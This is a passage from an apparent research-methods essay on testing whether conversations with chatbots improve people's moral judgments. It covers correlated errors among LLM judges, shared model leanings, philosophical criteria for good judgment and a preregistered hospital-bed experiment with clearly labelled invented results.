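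The proposals were also policies rather than moral cases. Many depend on facts that most people don't know, such as what biofuels can do for aviation, and learning those facts could shift people's views in the same direction, whoever supplies them. Agreement is harder to explain by new facts when raters already know the facts and disagree about values, as in the footbridge dilemma.

Besides warning that experts may bias a poll's briefing materials, the researchers note that deliberative polling grew out of Western liberal democracy, and that other traditions may have different ideas about what counts as good influence. Polls also go out of date, which is why the researchers left out immigration. And a chatbot might sometimes inform people better than a poll does, so it would be wrong to penalise it then for reaching a different result. The researchers therefore recommend using DeliberationBench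 to monitor models, not as a training target.

### How many independent suppliers are there?

A formula from survey statistics shows how much shared errors reduce the value of extra suppliers. Suppose there are n suppliers whose errors all have variance σ², and the correlation between any two suppliers' errors is ρ. The variance of their average error is then

(σ² / n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

If the suppliers were independent, the average of m of them would have an error variance of σ² / m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of independent suppliers:

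effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Six suppliers with ρ = 0.8 count as 6 / (1 + 5 × 0.8) = 1.2 independent ones. Adding more hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, which here is 1.25.

Several teams have applied the formula to models that act as judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, on items that 100 people had also labelled. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check product descriptions in online shops. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) had five models classify software, and *RoPoLL* (2026) had 13 models grade chatbot answers. In the table, the correlation for the software study and the effective numbers for *RoPoLL* are calculated from the published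 figures.

| Study | Judges | Average correlation | Effective number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages* | 5 | 0.52 | 1.6 |
| *RoPoLL* | 13 | 0.49 to 0.71 | 1.9 to 1.4 |

Shared errors make unanimous verdicts much less reliable. In Kohli's main test, all nine models gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 items, and about 9% of those answers were wrong. If the models' errors had been independent, the share would have been about 0.02%. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

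Choosing models from different developers helps only somewhat, because their errors can still be similar. The three pairs with the most similar errors in Kohli's study each combined models from two developers. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, but even 0.34 limits the effective number to about three. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models and found that the more accurate ones had more similar errors, even when their developers and designs differed. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing.

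Comparing agreement with random guessing overstates the evidence, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Even strangers fall for the same trick question. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) raises a similar objection to a 2025 paper by Jiang and colleagues, which reported that different models write strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests. The 2025 paper compared answers to the same request with answers to unrelated ones, which naturally have little in common. When Schaeffer and colleagues looked only at answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% of the pairs still exceeded the original threshold for similarity. The original pairs exceeded it two to three times as often, so some similarity remained unexplained, but we can't tell whether it is unusual without answers from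 people.

In the hospital study, too, groups will give similar ratings partly because they read about the same two patients. A useful comparison would be six groups that each talk to a different person. If those groups end 12 points apart on average and the chatbots' groups end 3 points apart, the chatbots are more alike than the people are. Kohli estimates that panels of ten people are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as the nine models. But that estimate treats the people as interchangeable, so it doesn't account for leanings that some of them share and may be too high.

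Calculating ρ requires knowing which answers are errors, and all of these studies had reference labels to identify them. If six models agree that torturing someone for fun is wrong, that agreement is not a shared bias. But disputed moral cases have no reference labels, so researchers can measure how similar the suppliers are, but not how much of the similarity is error. The 0.8 in the example is therefore an assumption, and a study should show how its conclusions change if ρ is 0.2 or 0.5 instead.

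### Do the models lean the same way?

There is fairly strong evidence that models share political leanings. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) had eight models write about 212 political issues, using requests modelled on those of real users. Every model took a consistent stance on at least 70% of the issues, counting neutrality as a stance, and the stances were very similar across models. On 20 issues with suitable survey data, all eight models were closer to Democratic than to Republican voters.

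Newer tests mostly agree. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), seven of the eight models leaned left, and the eighth, Grok, was slightly but not significantly to the right on average. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) found that larger models mostly leaned left and libertarian, but warns against treating this as proof of a stable ideology. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), nine models all leaned the same way on 8 of 24 issues. They did not all agree on the other 16, so researchers could still find suppliers with different leanings on those issues.

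In moral cases, the models' reasons may be more alike than their verdicts. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, people and models judged everyday acts and chose which of ten principles, such as harm or promise-keeping, made an act wrong. The researchers measured overlap as the number of principles that two judges both chose, divided by the number that either chose. It averaged 0.69 between three leading models, 0.42 between people and 0.35 between a person and a model. The agreement rates for verdicts were much closer, at 91% among the leading models and 88% among the people. The models may just have followed the instructions for choosing principles more uniformly, but *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* reports a similar pattern. The ten values that models mentioned most made up 82% of the values in their explanations, compared with 35% for people's top ten.

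If all six chatbots discuss harm and none mentions what a hospital owes someone who has waited, six groups of raters could each reason well from similar, incomplete considerations and still converge on a poor answer.

However, Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, found that many models differed from one another and from a representative human sample on a questionnaire about moral concerns such as care, fairness and loyalty. These differences grew as models became more capable. This is compatible with the other findings if models describe their priorities differently in a questionnaire but offer similar reasons when discussing a case. A model's behavior in conversation is more relevant to choosing suppliers.

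### Splitting up the variation in ratings

When a study has many cases, raters and suppliers, researchers can estimate how much each contributes to the variation in ratings. They often use generalizability theory, which *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) applies to exam essays. It treats each score as a sum of separate parts:

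rating = overall mean + case + rater + supplier + case-by-supplier + remainder.

To estimate the parts, the researcher could have each rater discuss twelve cases, two with each of six suppliers, and rotate which supplier handles which case. No rater discusses the same case twice, but every supplier discusses every case with some raters. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 25, their variance is 625, and it might divide like this:

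| Part | Variance | What it means |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Case | 250 | Some acts get higher ratings than others |
| Rater | 125 | Some people are more lenient than others |
| Supplier | 10 | Some suppliers raise ratings in general |
| Case-by-supplier | 40 | A supplier raises ratings on some cases and lowers them on others |
| Remainder | 200 | Individual views of particular cases, and instability |

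The two supplier parts make up only 8% of the total, but their combined variance is 50, so swapping one supplier for another would typically change a case's average rating by √(2 × 50), or 10 points. The remainder is four times as large, but it mostly cancels when the researcher averages over many raters. A supplier's leaning doesn't cancel this way because it affects all of that supplier's raters.

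Recruiting more people therefore can't solve the problem. With two suppliers, the standard error of a case's average is at least √(50 / 2), or 5 points, however many raters take part. With six suppliers, it is at least 2.9 points. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) makes the equivalent point about tests that models grade, where only adding judges, not adding questions, addresses a judge's tendency to favour particular systems.

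The supplier's share can be much larger when the models themselves give the scores. In one result from *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), seven models scored the same set of calls, and differences between the calls accounted for only about 34% of the variance. About 33% came from some models scoring consistently higher than others, and 32% came from models disagreeing about particular calls.

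Splitting the variance can't reveal a shared bias. If all six chatbots raise the hospital rating by 10 points, the analysis attributes those points to the case, just as it would if the hospital's decision were more acceptable. Comparing the rating with that of a no-information group shows that the chatbots changed it, but not whether the change was an improvement.

### Finding suppliers that differ more

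Six chatbots with ρ = 0.8 are equivalent to 1.2 independent suppliers, and a seventh raises that number only to 1.21. Adding one person whose errors are unrelated to theirs raises it to 2.2, provided the researcher gives that person nearly as much weight as the six chatbots together. A researcher with money for one more supplier should therefore usually look for something other than another similar chatbot.

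The suppliers could come from several human traditions. For example, a Confucian scholar, a Catholic bioethicist and a utilitarian philosopher could each prepare material on the hospital case. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) reviews studies suggesting that models' values tend to resemble those of the United States and English-speaking Protestant countries, so traditions from elsewhere are especially likely to add perspectives that models lack. But people from different traditions can share a bias too. For much of history, traditions that disagreed about much else accepted slavery. Using one editor to make all the human material match a chatbot's format may also introduce a new bias.

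Models with different training are easier to put in the same format. Kohli calculates that halving the correlation in his panel, from 0.39 to 0.20, would raise its effective number from 2.2 to 3.5. Changing the language of the conversation may also help, since *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* found that this changed models' stances more than the other prompting methods it tested. Telling one model to play several characters is easier, but the characters may share the model's facts and blind spots.

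The disagreeing parties could also choose the suppliers. In the hospital case, a group representing patients with poor chances of survival might pick one advocate, and intensive-care doctors another. Neither side could complain that the researcher had given it a weak spokesperson, and if both advocates led raters to about the same score, the researcher's leaning would be unlikely to explain the agreement. Points that both advocates concede would be particularly informative. The method works less well for people who have no organisation to choose for them, such as future patients. A richer group may also be able to hire a better advocate.

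### Do reasonable raters have to agree?

Moral pluralists object that well-informed, careful people can weigh values differently without anyone being mistaken. One rater may care most about saving lives, and another about treating patients as equals. If a chatbot moves both their ratings to 55, it may have removed a reasonable difference rather than corrected an error. On this view, the greater spread of opinion after the conversations in DeliberationBench is not necessarily a fault.

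This is a good objection to expecting all raters to agree, but a weaker one to expecting one rater to reach about the same answer with different suppliers. Suppose raters who put saving lives first end at 68 with model A and 66 with model B, while those who put equal treatment first end at 33 and 35. The two groups still disagree by more than 30 points, but their ratings hardly depend on which model they talked to. If the first group had ended at 75 with A and 50 with B, its members' values would not explain the 25-point difference.

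Researchers can test this by asking raters about their values, grouping them by those values, and comparing suppliers within each group. They have to ask before the study, because a supplier that changes how raters judge the hospital may also change what they say they value. If both suppliers leave out the same fact, though, each group can still reach a stable answer that its members would reject if they learned that fact.

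## What would count as evidence that a moral judgment improved?

In the best case for the hospital study, raters end near 55 whether they talk to model A or model B, and they give about the same rating when researchers hide the study's purpose and again two weeks later. Steering by either model would then be a poor explanation for the difference from the no-information group's 42. But both models may have left out the same fact, so both groups could have moved toward a worse answer. To call the rise an improvement, researchers need a standard for better judgment, chosen before they see the ratings.

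### What philosophers have asked of a good judge

In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), John Rawls tried to say whose moral judgments deserve trust, and when. His competent judge has ordinary intelligence, knows the facts of the case, looks for reasons on both sides and tries to allow for their own prejudices. The judge can also imagine each person's interests as if they were the judge's own. Rawls called a competent judge's verdict "considered" only if the judge had nothing to gain or fear from it, had looked into the facts, had given everyone concerned a fair hearing and felt certain. Other competent judges also had to reach the same verdict on similar cases.

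Rawls did not define competent judges by the verdicts or principles they accept, because he wanted to support moral principles by showing that they fit competent judges' verdicts. That argument would have been circular if only people who already held those principles counted as competent. The hospital study needs the same precaution, because a researcher who counts raters as improved when they come to favour saving the most lives has only measured their agreement with the researcher.

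Rawls's conditions, applied strictly, would rule out the hospital case, because he excluded hypothetical cases and any on which competent judges disagree. He wanted secure starting points, while people mostly want help with hard cases. His conditions are therefore more useful here as directions in which a judgment can improve than as strict requirements.

Rawls later proposed reflective equilibrium, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes as the mutual adjustment of principles and judgments. Suppose a rater believes that hospitals should always save the patient most likely to survive, but is appalled by moving someone out of a bed to make room for a patient with better odds. The rater has to revise either the principle or the judgment. In the "wide" version, which Rawls doubted anyone could ever finish, the rater also considers rival principles,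 the arguments for them, and relevant theories from fields such as psychology.

In Roderick Firth's theory, an act is right if a judge with no human limits would approve of it. The judge's traits, as listed by the Swiss university EPFL, include knowing every nonmoral fact, being able to perceive or imagine everything vividly, having no personal stake or passion, and being consistent. Richard Brandt applied a similar idea to desires, calling a desire rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts.

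These accounts suggest several tests of whether a rater has lost a false belief or a bias, although nobody can measure how far the rater is from an all-knowing observer.

### Does the rating rest on true beliefs?

The simplest test is a quiz in which raters estimate each patient's chance of survival, how reliable such estimates are, and how long each patient has waited. Researchers then compare the raters' errors with those of the no-information group.

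Fewer errors are not enough, because the rating may not depend on the beliefs that improved. To find out, the researcher can give different survival figures to separate groups who never talk to a chatbot. Suppose their mean rating rises by 2 points for every 10 points of difference between the two patients' chances. Raters without information think the difference is 10 points, and those who have talked to model A think it is 40, which is closer to the true figure of 50. Then

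shift due to the corrected belief = 0.2 × (40 − 10) = 6 points.

Model A's raters ended 13 points above the no-information group, so the correction accounts for a little under half of the difference.

Learning something true can make a judgment worse. Suppose raters who know all the relevant facts give the hospital's decision a 45, those who know nothing give it 42, and model A's raters, who know only the survival figures, give it 55. Model A's raters know more than the uninformed group, but their rating is 10 points from the fully informed one instead of 3. The quiz should therefore cover facts that model A left out, and people who favour each patient should help write it. Even a perfect quiz score does not guarantee a good judgment, because someone can know every fact about the patients and not care what happens to them.

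Experiments on factual beliefs, such as the one with an AI tutor that corrected misconceptions about psychology, measure this kind of improvement directly. The experiments on moral advice by Lyu and colleagues and by Landes and colleagues measured how far judgments moved, but not whether people knew more or contradicted themselves less.

### Does the rating respond to the right things?

A better judgment should change when relevant details change, but not when only irrelevant ones do. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong give the example of promises. People can reasonably say that someone should break one promise but keep another if keeping the first would do great harm.

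In the hospital study, researchers could randomly vary the sex of the patient who gets the bed, which should not affect the ratings, and whether the patients' chances of survival are 70% and 20% or 52% and 50%, which should. Suppose the patient's sex changes the mean rating by 8 points among raters without information and by 3 points among model A's raters, while the survival figures change it by 4 points in the first group and 15 in the second. Both differences would suggest that judgment improved among model A's raters.

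Researchers should compare groups rather than a single rater's two answers, because they could easily mistake the ordinary instability of one person's ratings for bias.

Someone who gives every decision a 50 ignores all irrelevant details, so passing the first test means little without passing the second. A rater can also pass both and still judge badly. For example, one rater might turn away a patient who had waited all night because another had a slightly better chance of survival. The chance of survival is relevant, but this rater gives it far too much weight. Another rater may have a prejudice that the researchers didn't think to test for.

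### Philosophers and the order of the questions

In *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested the consistency of moral judgments among 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Participants rated two ways of saving five people from a runaway boxcar on a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). One was Switch, a version of the switch dilemma. The other was either Push, which resembles the footbridge dilemma, or Drop, in which someone pulls a lever that drops a person into the boxcar's path.

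People rated Switch 3.2 on average when it came first and 4.2 when it came second. On a scale from 0 to 100, the difference is about 17 points, which is more than model A's whole effect. People gave Push and Switch the same rating 24% of the time if they saw Switch first and 45% if they saw it second. The order of two questions has no obvious bearing on whether an act is wrong, so this looks like a clear inconsistency.

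The order affected philosophers about as much as it affected other academics. The effect was no smaller among philosophers who specialised in ethics, claimed expertise on these problems or said they already had a stable opinion. Comparisons within the group of philosophers could have missed moderate differences, but the main comparison could reliably detect quite a small one.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked half of the participants to reflect by considering arguments on both sides and other versions of each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long as the others, with a median of 98 seconds instead of 49 on the first case, but there was no sign that this reduced the order effects.

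Wording had a large effect too. In one scenario, a disease was expected to kill 800 people, and participants chose between a safe programme and a gamble with the same expected number of survivors. Among philosophers, 79% chose the gamble when the options described how many people would die, compared with 32% when they described how many would be saved. Some readers may take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, which would make the difference more reasonable. But when participants saw a second scenario with the opposite wording, their choices were closer to an even split, which this explanation does not predict.

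A minute and a half of thought is a weak test of the reflection Rawls had in mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that people seeking a wide reflective equilibrium could learn about order and framing effects from psychology and compensate for them. That may work over months of reflection. But philosophers who already knew about framing effects were just as susceptible to them, so researchers should not rely on raters to correct themselves. Randomising the order of the cases keeps order effects from favouring one group.

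The experiment also raises a problem for reflective equilibrium. After rating the cases, participants considered a version of the doctrine of double effect, which holds that using someone's death as a means is worse than causing it as a side effect. Among non-philosophers, 60% of those who had seen Push agreed, compared with 50% of those who had seen Drop. Yet both cases use the victim's death as a means and differ mainly in physical contact. People may have disliked the shove and then adopted a principle that seemed to explain why Push was worse than Switch. Their principle and judgment would then agree only because the same reaction had shaped both. The difference among philosophers was smaller and not statistically significant.

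### A consistency test can favour one theory

Nearly everyone agrees that the order of two questions should not matter, so it is an easy case. Suppose a researcher instead measures consistency by whether raters treat Switch and Push alike, on the grounds that both acts kill one person to save five. Three imaginary raters score the acts on the hospital study's scale, where 100 means clearly permissible.

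| What the rater believes | Switch | Push | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only the number of lives matters | 85 | 85 | 0 |
| Killing is always wrong | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Using a death as a means is worse than causing one as a side effect | 80 | 25 | 55 |

The third rater seems badly inconsistent, but is applying a principle that about 60% of the philosophers in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study accepted.

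The researcher could add more pairs with equal outcomes, such as refusing a patient a bed and removing a patient from one. The rater who thinks killing is always wrong may also think removing a patient is worse than refusing one, and would then fail that pair too. With enough such pairs, only a utilitarian is sure to pass every time. Another researcher could just as easily favour rule-minded raters by using pairs in which people tell the same lie with different consequences, and treating the consequences as irrelevant.

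In the actual experiment, 54% of participants who were not told to reflect rated the two boxcar cases equally, compared with 39% of those who were. The data cannot show whether this change was an improvement. Reflection made people less consistent if the difference between the cases is morally irrelevant, but it made more of them notice something important if using a death as a means is worse.

Utilitarians can argue that the difference between pushing someone to his death and diverting a trolley is morally irrelevant. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peter Singer suggests that pushing disturbs us because our ancestors evolved to react to violence at close quarters, whereas diverting a trolley has been possible for only a century or two. He sees no moral importance in how long each way of killing has been possible. But evolution probably also shaped our concern for saving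 lives, so an evolutionary origin alone cannot discredit the aversion to pushing without also discrediting that concern.

Researchers can avoid much of this problem by asking supporters of several moral theories to classify the pairs in advance, then using in the main test only the pairs whose differences they all consider morally irrelevant. Researchers can also ask raters beforehand which differences matter and score each rater against their own answers. That is fairer to the third rater, but it would give a perfect score to someone who consistently favours patients of one religion and says that religion matters.

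### Can the rater state the other side's case?

Rawls required a judge to give each person's interests the same care as their own. Researchers can test something close to this by asking raters who approve of the hospital's decision to write the best case for the patient who arrived first. People who side with that patient then read these texts, mixed with some by others who also side with the patient, and say whether each author seems to share their view.

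The acceptance rate for genuine texts shows how high a score to expect. Suppose readers judge as genuine 70% of the genuine texts, 30% of the texts by model A's raters, and 50% of the texts by raters who heard both sides. The balanced conversation would then have taught people more about the opposing view, even if both groups gave the hospital the same rating. Raters should write their texts without the chatbot, preferably about a new case.

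This test measures understanding, but people can understand a view without giving it fair weight. A skilled lawyer might state the patient's case well and still ignore it for money. A nurse with excellent judgment might fail because of poor writing. Someone who can't argue convincingly for slavery can still be right that it is wrong. The test is most useful in close cases, where people disagree and neither side can easily dismiss the other.

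### Does the judgment survive learning how the supplier worked?

Rawls's judge tries to know what might be distorting a judgment, and Brandt asked whether a desire would persist once a person knew the facts. Researchers can apply both ideas by telling raters, after the conversation, that model A favoured saving the most lives and left out the uncertainty of the survival figures, and then asking them to judge the case again. If their mean falls from 55 to 47, while a group that reads an equally long but harmless description of model A stays at 55, then the disclosure reversed 8 points of the 13-point shift.

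One group should learn only about model A's leaning, and another only the missing fact. If learning the missing fact causes the whole drop, raters are probably correcting their beliefs. If learning about the leaning causes it, they may be rejecting good reasons because they dislike the source. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that showing people a chatbot's instructions can roughly halve its effect without refuting anything it said.

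A rating that people still defend may not be any better, since choice-blindness experiments showed that people can defend even answers they never gave. Thorough indoctrination would also leave people happy with how they were indoctrinated. Researchers can guard against this by asking raters before the conversation whether they would trust a judgment formed through it. Approval both before and after the conversation is stronger evidence of improvement than approval only afterwards. Still, a narrow-minded rater might reject in advance the conversation that would have helped them most.

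### Which ideal rater?

All these tests point toward an ideal rater who knows the facts, has no prejudice and has had plenty of time to think. Some philosophers go further and hold that a person should value whatever an idealised version of that person would value. Critics object that there are many reasonable ways to idealise someone, which may lead to different answers.

Two versions of the same rater could learn the same facts in a different order and judge a case differently. One spends a year studying survival statistics and then a year listening to patients who waited for treatment, and the other does the reverse. The first sees the patients' stories as exceptions to the statistics, while the second thinks the statistics leave out what matters. One rates the hospital's decision at 70 and the other at 35. More facts can't settle which version is the ideal one, because both already have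 all the facts. Firth's list doesn't settle it either, because it includes both vivid imagination and freedom from passion but no rule for when they conflict.

The rater could choose the procedure, but people can be unsure about that too, or choose badly, for example by preferring a procedure that shuts out all unwelcome evidence. Relying on what an idealised version of the rater would choose assumes that we already know how to idealise the rater.

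One reply is that the procedures may converge. Researchers can test this on a small scale by having three groups of raters spend a week on several cases, one reading alone, one holding discussions and one meeting patients. Suppose the groups rate the hospital's decision at 50, 58 and 71. All three ratings are above 42, which supports the claim that unaided raters are too harsh, but they differ too much to give any exact rating much support. If the same groups all give a 5 to a hospital that saves the bed for a doctor's cousin, the objection is weak in that case.

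Another reply is that some vagueness is tolerable. We can't say exactly how many hairs a man must lose to be bald, but some men clearly are. Similarly, a judgment that no reasonable idealisation supports may well be mistaken, even if the idealisations disagree about much else.

Some people who accept the objection conclude that idealised selves are only advisers, and that even someone who knew exactly how they would judge after ideal reflection would still have to decide how far to trust it. This seems right if nothing beyond our own attitudes makes a moral judgment correct, but not everyone accepts that.

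### A realist, a constructivist and a pluralist

Whether the objection is damaging depends on what makes a moral judgment correct in the first place.

| View | What makes a judgment correct | What would count as improvement | What would not be enough |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Realist | Moral facts that do not depend on what anyone thinks | Removing known causes of error, or agreement between independent judges | The rater's own approval |
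| Constructivist | Being the result of the right kind of reasoning | Reasoning that follows the proper procedure more closely | Agreement after a one-sided process |
| Pluralist | Support from good reasons, which more than one answer may have | A better fit with the facts and the rater's considered values | Moving closer to other raters |

For a realist, reflection is like a measuring instrument. If two careful procedures give 70 and 35, at least one is misleading, but there can still be a right answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Brink combines reflective equilibrium with realism, while Rawls claimed objectivity only for limited political purposes. The objection is more serious for a constructivist, who holds that the right procedure produces the right answer and so has to say which procedure is right.

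T. M. Scanlon's position is more pluralist. When two people reach different equilibria, he suggests finding where their reasoning diverged and asking whether either made a worse decision there. If neither did, both views may be equally justified. But he does not assume that people are justified just because they have reflected conscientiously.

Suppose two raters both start at 50. After they correct their factual errors and work through their principles, one ends at 68 and the other at 33. A pluralist could say that both judgments improved. A realist could say that both raters now have better grounds, though at most one of them has the right answer. A constructivist would ask whether both followed the same fair procedure.

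All three should count it as an improvement when a false belief that was affecting the rating is corrected, or when an order effect disappears. Researchers can therefore call these changes improvements without first settling what morality is. They cannot do the same with agreement between raters, because it matters a good deal to many realists and much less to pluralists.

### Can copying a better judge be an improvement?

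If model A's judgments are better than most people's, a rater who simply adopts them will give better answers, but many philosophers would deny that the rater has improved.

Landes and colleagues review the debate over moral deference. When a physicist says that there are more than four phases of matter, most of us believe it without checking, and nobody objects. It seems odder to simply take the word of a friend, a priest or an ethics professor that eating meat is wrong. Alison Hills and others argue that such deference limits moral growth, because people develop their own understanding by weighing reasons for themselves. Other critics call deference inauthentic, or say that it deprives the community of the person's own contribution.

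New cases like those suggested for the follow-up can test the claim about understanding by distinguishing raters who understood model A's reasons from those who only copied its verdict.

Other writers on AI ethics stress reliability and would prefer to leave moral decisions to a morally superior agent. The case for this is strongest when people have reason to distrust their own judgment. A doctor choosing between two patients, one of them the doctor's brother, should probably let a colleague decide, even without being able to follow all the colleague's reasons. Refusing to defer would preserve the doctor's independence but risk treating the other patient unfairly.

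Even if only correct answers count, deferring to an adviser can lead to fewer of them in the long run. Suppose that, on cases with known answers, the adviser is right 90% of the time and an unaided rater 70%. A rater who defers on 100 cases will get 90 right. A rater who works through the adviser's reasons instead might get only 80 right, but still get 80% right when working alone afterwards. Deferring then gains 10 correct answers now and loses 10 on every 100 later cases judged without the adviser, so it produces more correct answers overall only if the rater will face fewer than 100 such cases alone. Hills's objection does not depend on this calculation, since she values understanding for more than the correct answers it produces.

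The harder problem is identifying the better judge. Raters can check an adviser on clear cases, but an adviser who gets those right may still do badly on disputed ones. Landes and colleagues add that language models give advice without any commitment to its truth, which makes deferring to them especially inappropriate. A model could be reliable without such a commitment, as a thermometer is, but someone would have to establish that first. Their stronger point is that people who weigh the reasons don't need to trust the adviser nearly as much, because a good reason is still good when it comes from a bad source. Weighing reasons protects people less when the reasons rest on facts they can't check.

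People can also defer in part, giving some weight to an adviser's opinion and some to the reasons. This is often sensible in private life, but it is a bigger problem in a study that collects moral ratings to check or train AI models. Even if model A is an excellent judge, raters who only repeat its verdicts give the researchers model A's judgments instead of their own.

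## How can the designs be combined in one study?

One experiment can combine most of these designs if all raters follow the same schedule and only their information differs. In a full version of the hospital study, the researcher randomly assigns 2,880 people to six groups of 480, and everyone rates the decision about the last bed. Each person also rates one of 24 similar cases, because a finding about one hospital bed may not hold for a kidney or a place in a shelter.

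### Six groups and three ratings

Participants in every group talk to a chatbot for the same length of time, so the groups differ only in what the chatbot tells them.

| Group | What the chatbot provides | What the group is for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No information | A chat about travel | Shows how ratings move by themselves |
| Restated case | The same case in other words | Shows the effect of a second look |
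| Bare recommendation | The restated case and model A's verdict | Shows the effect of a verdict |
| Model A | The verdict, with reasons to favour the likelier survivor | Shows what the reasons add |
| Model B | The opposite verdict, with reasons to favour the first arrival | Shows how much the supplier's leaning matters |
| Both sides | Half the time with A and half with B, in random order | Shows what is left of A's effect after a reply |

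The study then runs as follows:

1. In the first session, raters say how much they value saving lives and equal treatment. They rate the bed case and one of the 24 others.
2. They talk to their group's chatbot about both cases, or about travel.
3. They rate both cases again, say how sure they are, and take a short quiz on the facts.
4. Three weeks later, they get a seemingly unrelated survey about a dozen decisions by public services. It includes the bed case with new names and two cases they have never seen.
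5. At the end, they say what they thought the survey was about, and the researcher explains the disguise.

A three-week delay is a compromise, because a longer wait tests persistence better but loses more raters. *Designing Information Provision Experiments* (Haaland, Roth and Wohlfart, 2021), a review of economists' experiments, puts the usual delay at one to eight weeks. It also describes how Haaland and Roth hid the link between two surveys. A market research company sent generic invitations that mentioned only the pay and the expected length. The second survey had its own consent form and opened with questions about people's backgrounds and unrelated issues.

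### A control group with no information, or with different information?

Haaland and colleagues distinguish a passive control group, which gets no information, from an active one, which gets different information. Any message can draw attention to a topic or make people feel less uncertain, so comparison with an active group helps to isolate the effect of a message's content. Comparison with a passive group is useful for deciding whether to provide the information at all.

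The hospital study needs to compare model A with both model B and no information, because the comparison with model B does not show whether either conversation moved people away from their unaided view, and the comparison with no information cannot separate the effect of A's leaning from the effect of discussing the case with anyone.

The two comparisons also weight raters differently. Raters who already know the patients' chances of survival learn little from model A, so they add little to the difference from the no-information group. They may still react to model B's warning that such estimates are unreliable. Haaland and colleagues say that an active control therefore captures effects for a broader population. *Interpreting TSLS Estimators in Information Provision Experiments* (2023) says this is not exactly true, and that the active design may instead weight people with different starting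 beliefs more equally.

Their review also points to a flaw in the hospital study. People's numerical answers can shift toward a number they have just seen, which psychologists call anchoring. Raters learn from Model A that one patient has a 70% chance of survival before they rate the decision from 0 to 100, so the number 70 itself could cause some of the rise in their ratings. Raters should also answer on a scale of words, from "clearly wrong" to "clearly permissible". The later survey also helps, because anchoring fades quickly.

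The quiz matters because information often changes beliefs without changing attitudes. In one experiment that Haaland and colleagues describe, accurate figures made Americans 12 percentage points more likely to believe that income inequality had grown, but left their policy preferences largely unchanged. If model A's raters kept their ratings, the quiz would help the researcher tell whether they had learned the survival figures without changing their judgments or had not paid attention. The quiz should also ask about the patients' ages, since raters may infer from a 20% chance of survival that the patient is very old.

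### What to settle in advance

Before recruiting anyone, the researcher should preregister the study by filing a dated plan that others can check. The plan should name five main comparisons: restated case versus no information, recommendation versus restated case, A versus recommendation, A versus B, and both sides versus no information. It should also state which way each model is expected to shift judgments on each case, what standard of improvement applies, and how large a difference must be to matter.

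The plan should also include rules for excluding people, based on answers given before the conversation so that exclusions cannot distort the results as selective dropout can. These rules can exclude most of a sample. Costello and colleagues began their first experiment with 3,988 people and analysed 1,290, mainly because so many had not described a conspiracy theory. They recruited a second wave when fewer people qualified than they had expected. Researchers should also specify in the plan what would trigger a second wave, because if they keep recruiting until a result becomes significant, they can find effects that do not exist.

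It should also commit the researcher to comparing effects directly. Suppose model A's reasons have a significant effect on the bed case but not on the kidney case. The two effects could still be almost the same size, with one just above the significance threshold and the other just below, so this result doesn't show that the reasons have a larger effect on the bed case. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, lists the mistake of inferring a difference this way as one reason so many studies seem to find that an effect depends on another variable.

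### Reading the results from top to bottom

The invented results below are group means for the bed case. The first rating averaged 40 in every group. Differences between groups have a 95% margin of error of about 2.4 points for the second rating and 2.8 for the third, which fewer people gave.

| Group | Second rating | Three weeks later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No information | 42 | 43 |
| Restated case | 42 | 43 |
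| Bare recommendation | 50 | 45 |
| Model A | 55 | 52 |
| Model B | 37 | 39 |
| Both sides | 47 | 47 |

Restating the case made no visible difference compared with the no-information group, whose 42 is the baseline for the other groups. The 90% interval for the difference runs from −2 to 2. If the plan treated differences under 3 points as negligible, the researcher can say that a second look had practically no effect.

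The bare recommendation also retold the case, so its 8 points come from the verdict rather than from seeing the case again. Model A's reasons added another 5 points, though anchoring could account for some of that increase.

Model B's raters ended 18 points below model A's, so the rating depends heavily on the supplier. A study that stopped at the fourth row might have reported 55 as what people think once they know more.

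Raters who heard both sides ended at 47. Those who heard only model A ended at 55, 13 points above the no-information group, so also hearing model B reduced the difference to 5 points. That makes 47 a better candidate than 55 for a well-informed rating, but it is not yet evidence of an improvement, because the two models may share a bias.

Three weeks later, the recommendation's effect had shrunk from 8 points to 2, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Model A's raters and model B's raters still differed by 13 points in a survey that seemed unrelated to the models, so a wish to please probably doesn't explain most of the gap.

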